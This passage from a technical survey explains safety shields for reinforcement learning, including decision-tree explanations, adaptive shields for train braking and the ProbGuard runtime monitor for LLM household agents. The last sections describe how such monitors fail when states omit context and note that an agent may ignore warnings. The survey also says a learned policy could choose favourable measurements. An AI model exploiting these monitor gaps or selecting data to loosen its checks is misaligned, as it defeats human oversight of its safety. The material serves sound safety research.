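People therefore have to check the requirement, but an ordinary shield is hard to check because it is a table with thousands of entries. A decision tree is easier to read. It sorts states by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the next car is less than 20 metres away, and lists the allowed actions at the end of each branch. But a single tree for a whole shield can become very large, because it has to reproduce the exact set of allowed actions in every state.

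*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) divides the explanation into three levels. It starts from a threshold shield that allows only the least risky action when every action's risk exceeds the threshold.

1. The first tree sorts all states into four categories. In "safe" states every action is within the threshold, in "critical" states only some are, and in "dangerous" states none are. In "unsafe" states the violation has already happened.
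2. For each group of critical or dangerous states, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows.
3. If a user asks why the shield blocks a particular action, a third tree shows the most likely ways in which it leads to an accident, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The method adds runs to this tree until their total probability reaches the threshold.

In one example, a car at position 3 is approaching an object at position 7, and the user asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that below 5 metres the car may only brake. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will reach position 5 in one step, where even braking cannot prevent a collision.

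The following table gives the sizes for four highway tasks, with the trees measured in nodes.

| Highway task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

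Individual trees can be much larger than the average. In the second task, one second-level tree has 81 nodes, while the others are small. Computing the trees took between about 1 and 17 seconds.

The trees only explain the shield, and the agent still runs under the original, so the method does not make the shield less safe or less permissive. The first-level tree also classifies every state correctly, so in the pedestrian model it would have to test whether the car is moving faster than 2 metres per second, and a reader could see at once that slow collisions do not count.

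Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the trees or can use them to find errors. They measure readability by the number of nodes, and small trees often depend on questions that an expert has written for the task, such as whether the car still has enough room to brake. The trees also cannot show a danger that depends on something the model leaves out, such as ice.

### An environment that changes

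Suppose a car fails to stop in time in 1 per cent of emergency stops in summer and 5 per cent in winter. A shield built from summer data has an interval around 1 per cent. Collecting more summer data narrows this interval, which then excludes the winter value with even greater confidence. The robust shields described earlier can cover both seasons if the designer makes the intervals wide enough, but the car then has to drive as cautiously in summer as in winter.

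An adaptive shield starts cautious and becomes more permissive as it learns about the current conditions. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger and colleagues) does this by giving old observations less weight, but it gives no bound on the error. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee by having an expert write the laws of motion with symbols for the unknown quantities.

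One example is a train that has to stop before a given point. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is c · u + w, where c and w are unknown. For instance, c may depend on the condition of the brakes and w on the slope. The shield uses a lower bound on c and an upper bound on w to calculate the weakest braking the train might have.

Suppose full braking is u = −1 m/s², and the shield initially has only the bounds c ≥ 0.5 and w ≤ 0.1. Full braking then slows the train by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the train needs up to 20²/(2 · 0.4) = 500 metres to stop, so the shield has to brake at least that far in advance. If measurements improve the bounds to c ≥ 0.85 and w ≤ 0.07, the distance falls to about 256 metres. The expert proves only once, with a proof assistant, that the rule is safe for all values that satisfy the bounds. While the train is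 running, the shield only inserts the current numbers.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield subtracts this probability from a total allowance for statistical errors, such as one in a million. Unlike a risk budget, this allowance covers errors in learning the bounds and does not permit dangerous actions. When it runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial allowance.

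A learned policy may decide how much of the allowance to use on each update and how to weight the measurements, but only without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that happen to make the brakes appear to work well. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control step.

The guarantee holds only if the expert supplies the correct form of the equations, initial bounds, the distribution of the measurement noise, and a fallback action that is always safe, such as full braking. The unknown quantities must also stay the same during a run, unless the model describes how they can vary. If the brakes wear out halfway through, a bound from the first half may be too optimistic. One version of the train example lets the slope vary along the track, but the expert must specify how quickly it can change. The shield then relies less on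 a measurement the farther the train has travelled since taking it.

Statistical methods that assume less about the equations also have difficulty when the dynamics change. Conformal prediction, for example, uses the size of past prediction errors to draw a region that should contain the next state. It assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which is rarely true of successive states in a run. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) therefore uses an adaptive version, which widens the region after a miss and narrows it when predictions succeed. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches a chosen rate, but this does not bound the probability that the next prediction misses. The method also needs a warm-up phase to collect its first errors.

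### An environment that reacts

The agent's own behaviour can also change the probabilities. Suppose other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car in 2 per cent of encounters. Once they notice that the car always brakes for them, they may do so in 10 per cent. An MDP with fixed probabilities cannot describe this change, because the drivers' behaviour depends on their experience with the car and not only on the current traffic situation.

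The safest remedy is to treat other agents as opponents. In the two-drone task in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone does. A robust MDP is less strict, since its adversary may react to the whole history but must keep the probabilities within their intervals. Both methods depend on a correct list of what the other agents can do. If the second drone can fly faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies.

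Guarding against the worst case also makes the agent behave oddly. When Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shield at a road junction, the shield switched on and off several times during a single approach because the other car usually did not behave as the worst case assumed.

### States that leave out what matters

In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Whether this Markov property holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. The right choice is obvious for a board game but much harder to make for an agent based on a large language model, whose next action can depend on everything in its instructions and previous conversation.

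*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) tests a runtime monitor for such agents. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert describes each situation with a few yes-or-no statements: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of answers is a state, so three statements give at most eight states.

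The monitor then estimates from recorded runs how often each state follows another. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times, which gives a probability of about 0.17. The method adds one imaginary observation to every transition the expert considers possible, so that unseen transitions are not treated as impossible. The result is a Markov chain, which has probabilities for the next state but no choice of actions. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state. If this exceeds a limit, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

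Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each Markov chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Highest accepted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
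| warn | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a low limit prevented most unsafe runs, but also most successful ones. Warnings left the agent far more useful, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

The monitor was also tested on a conventional self-driving system in a simulator. It raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios, in one case almost 39 seconds ahead. However, the only risk limit without false alarms was 0.7, and at that limit three of the seven alarms came less than a second before the violation. With a limit of 0.5, the monitor raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the safe scenarios.

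These experiments show that even a crude model can be useful, but the theorems for finite MDPs do not automatically apply to it. The first obstacle is the amount of data. Wang and colleagues had 30 runs for the household tasks and report that a PAC guarantee with an error of 0.1 would require between 530 and about 100,000.

The second problem is that the states may lack the Markov property. Suppose the agent is in the kitchen with the stove on. In half of these situations, its instructions still contain a reminder to turn the stove off, and the risk of an accident is 0.02. In the other half, the reminder is missing and the risk is 0.5. In the model, both cases are the same state, with a risk of 0.26, and more runs would only confirm this figure. With a limit of 0.3, the monitor never intervenes in this state, even when the true risk is 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their PAC analysis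 does not cover errors from an inadequate choice of states.

The third difference is that a Markov chain describes what the agent usually does, while a shield's model describes what each action could lead to. The chain therefore cannot identify the safest available action, which the proofs for shields require. A warning is only text, so the agent may ignore it. If the agent responds to it, the recorded runs no longer describe its behaviour, because they contain no warnings. The same problem arises when the developer replaces the language model or gives the agent new tools.

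The most direct remedy is to add the missing information to the state, such as whether the instructions still contain the reminder. Designers can look for such gaps by checking whether the same state leads to different outcomes depending on what happened before. The learning algorithm of Tappler and colleagues uses a similar test to decide which situations it may treat as the same state. But each yes-or-no statement added to the state can double the number of states, so 20 statements can produce about a million, and most of them would never appear in 30 runs.
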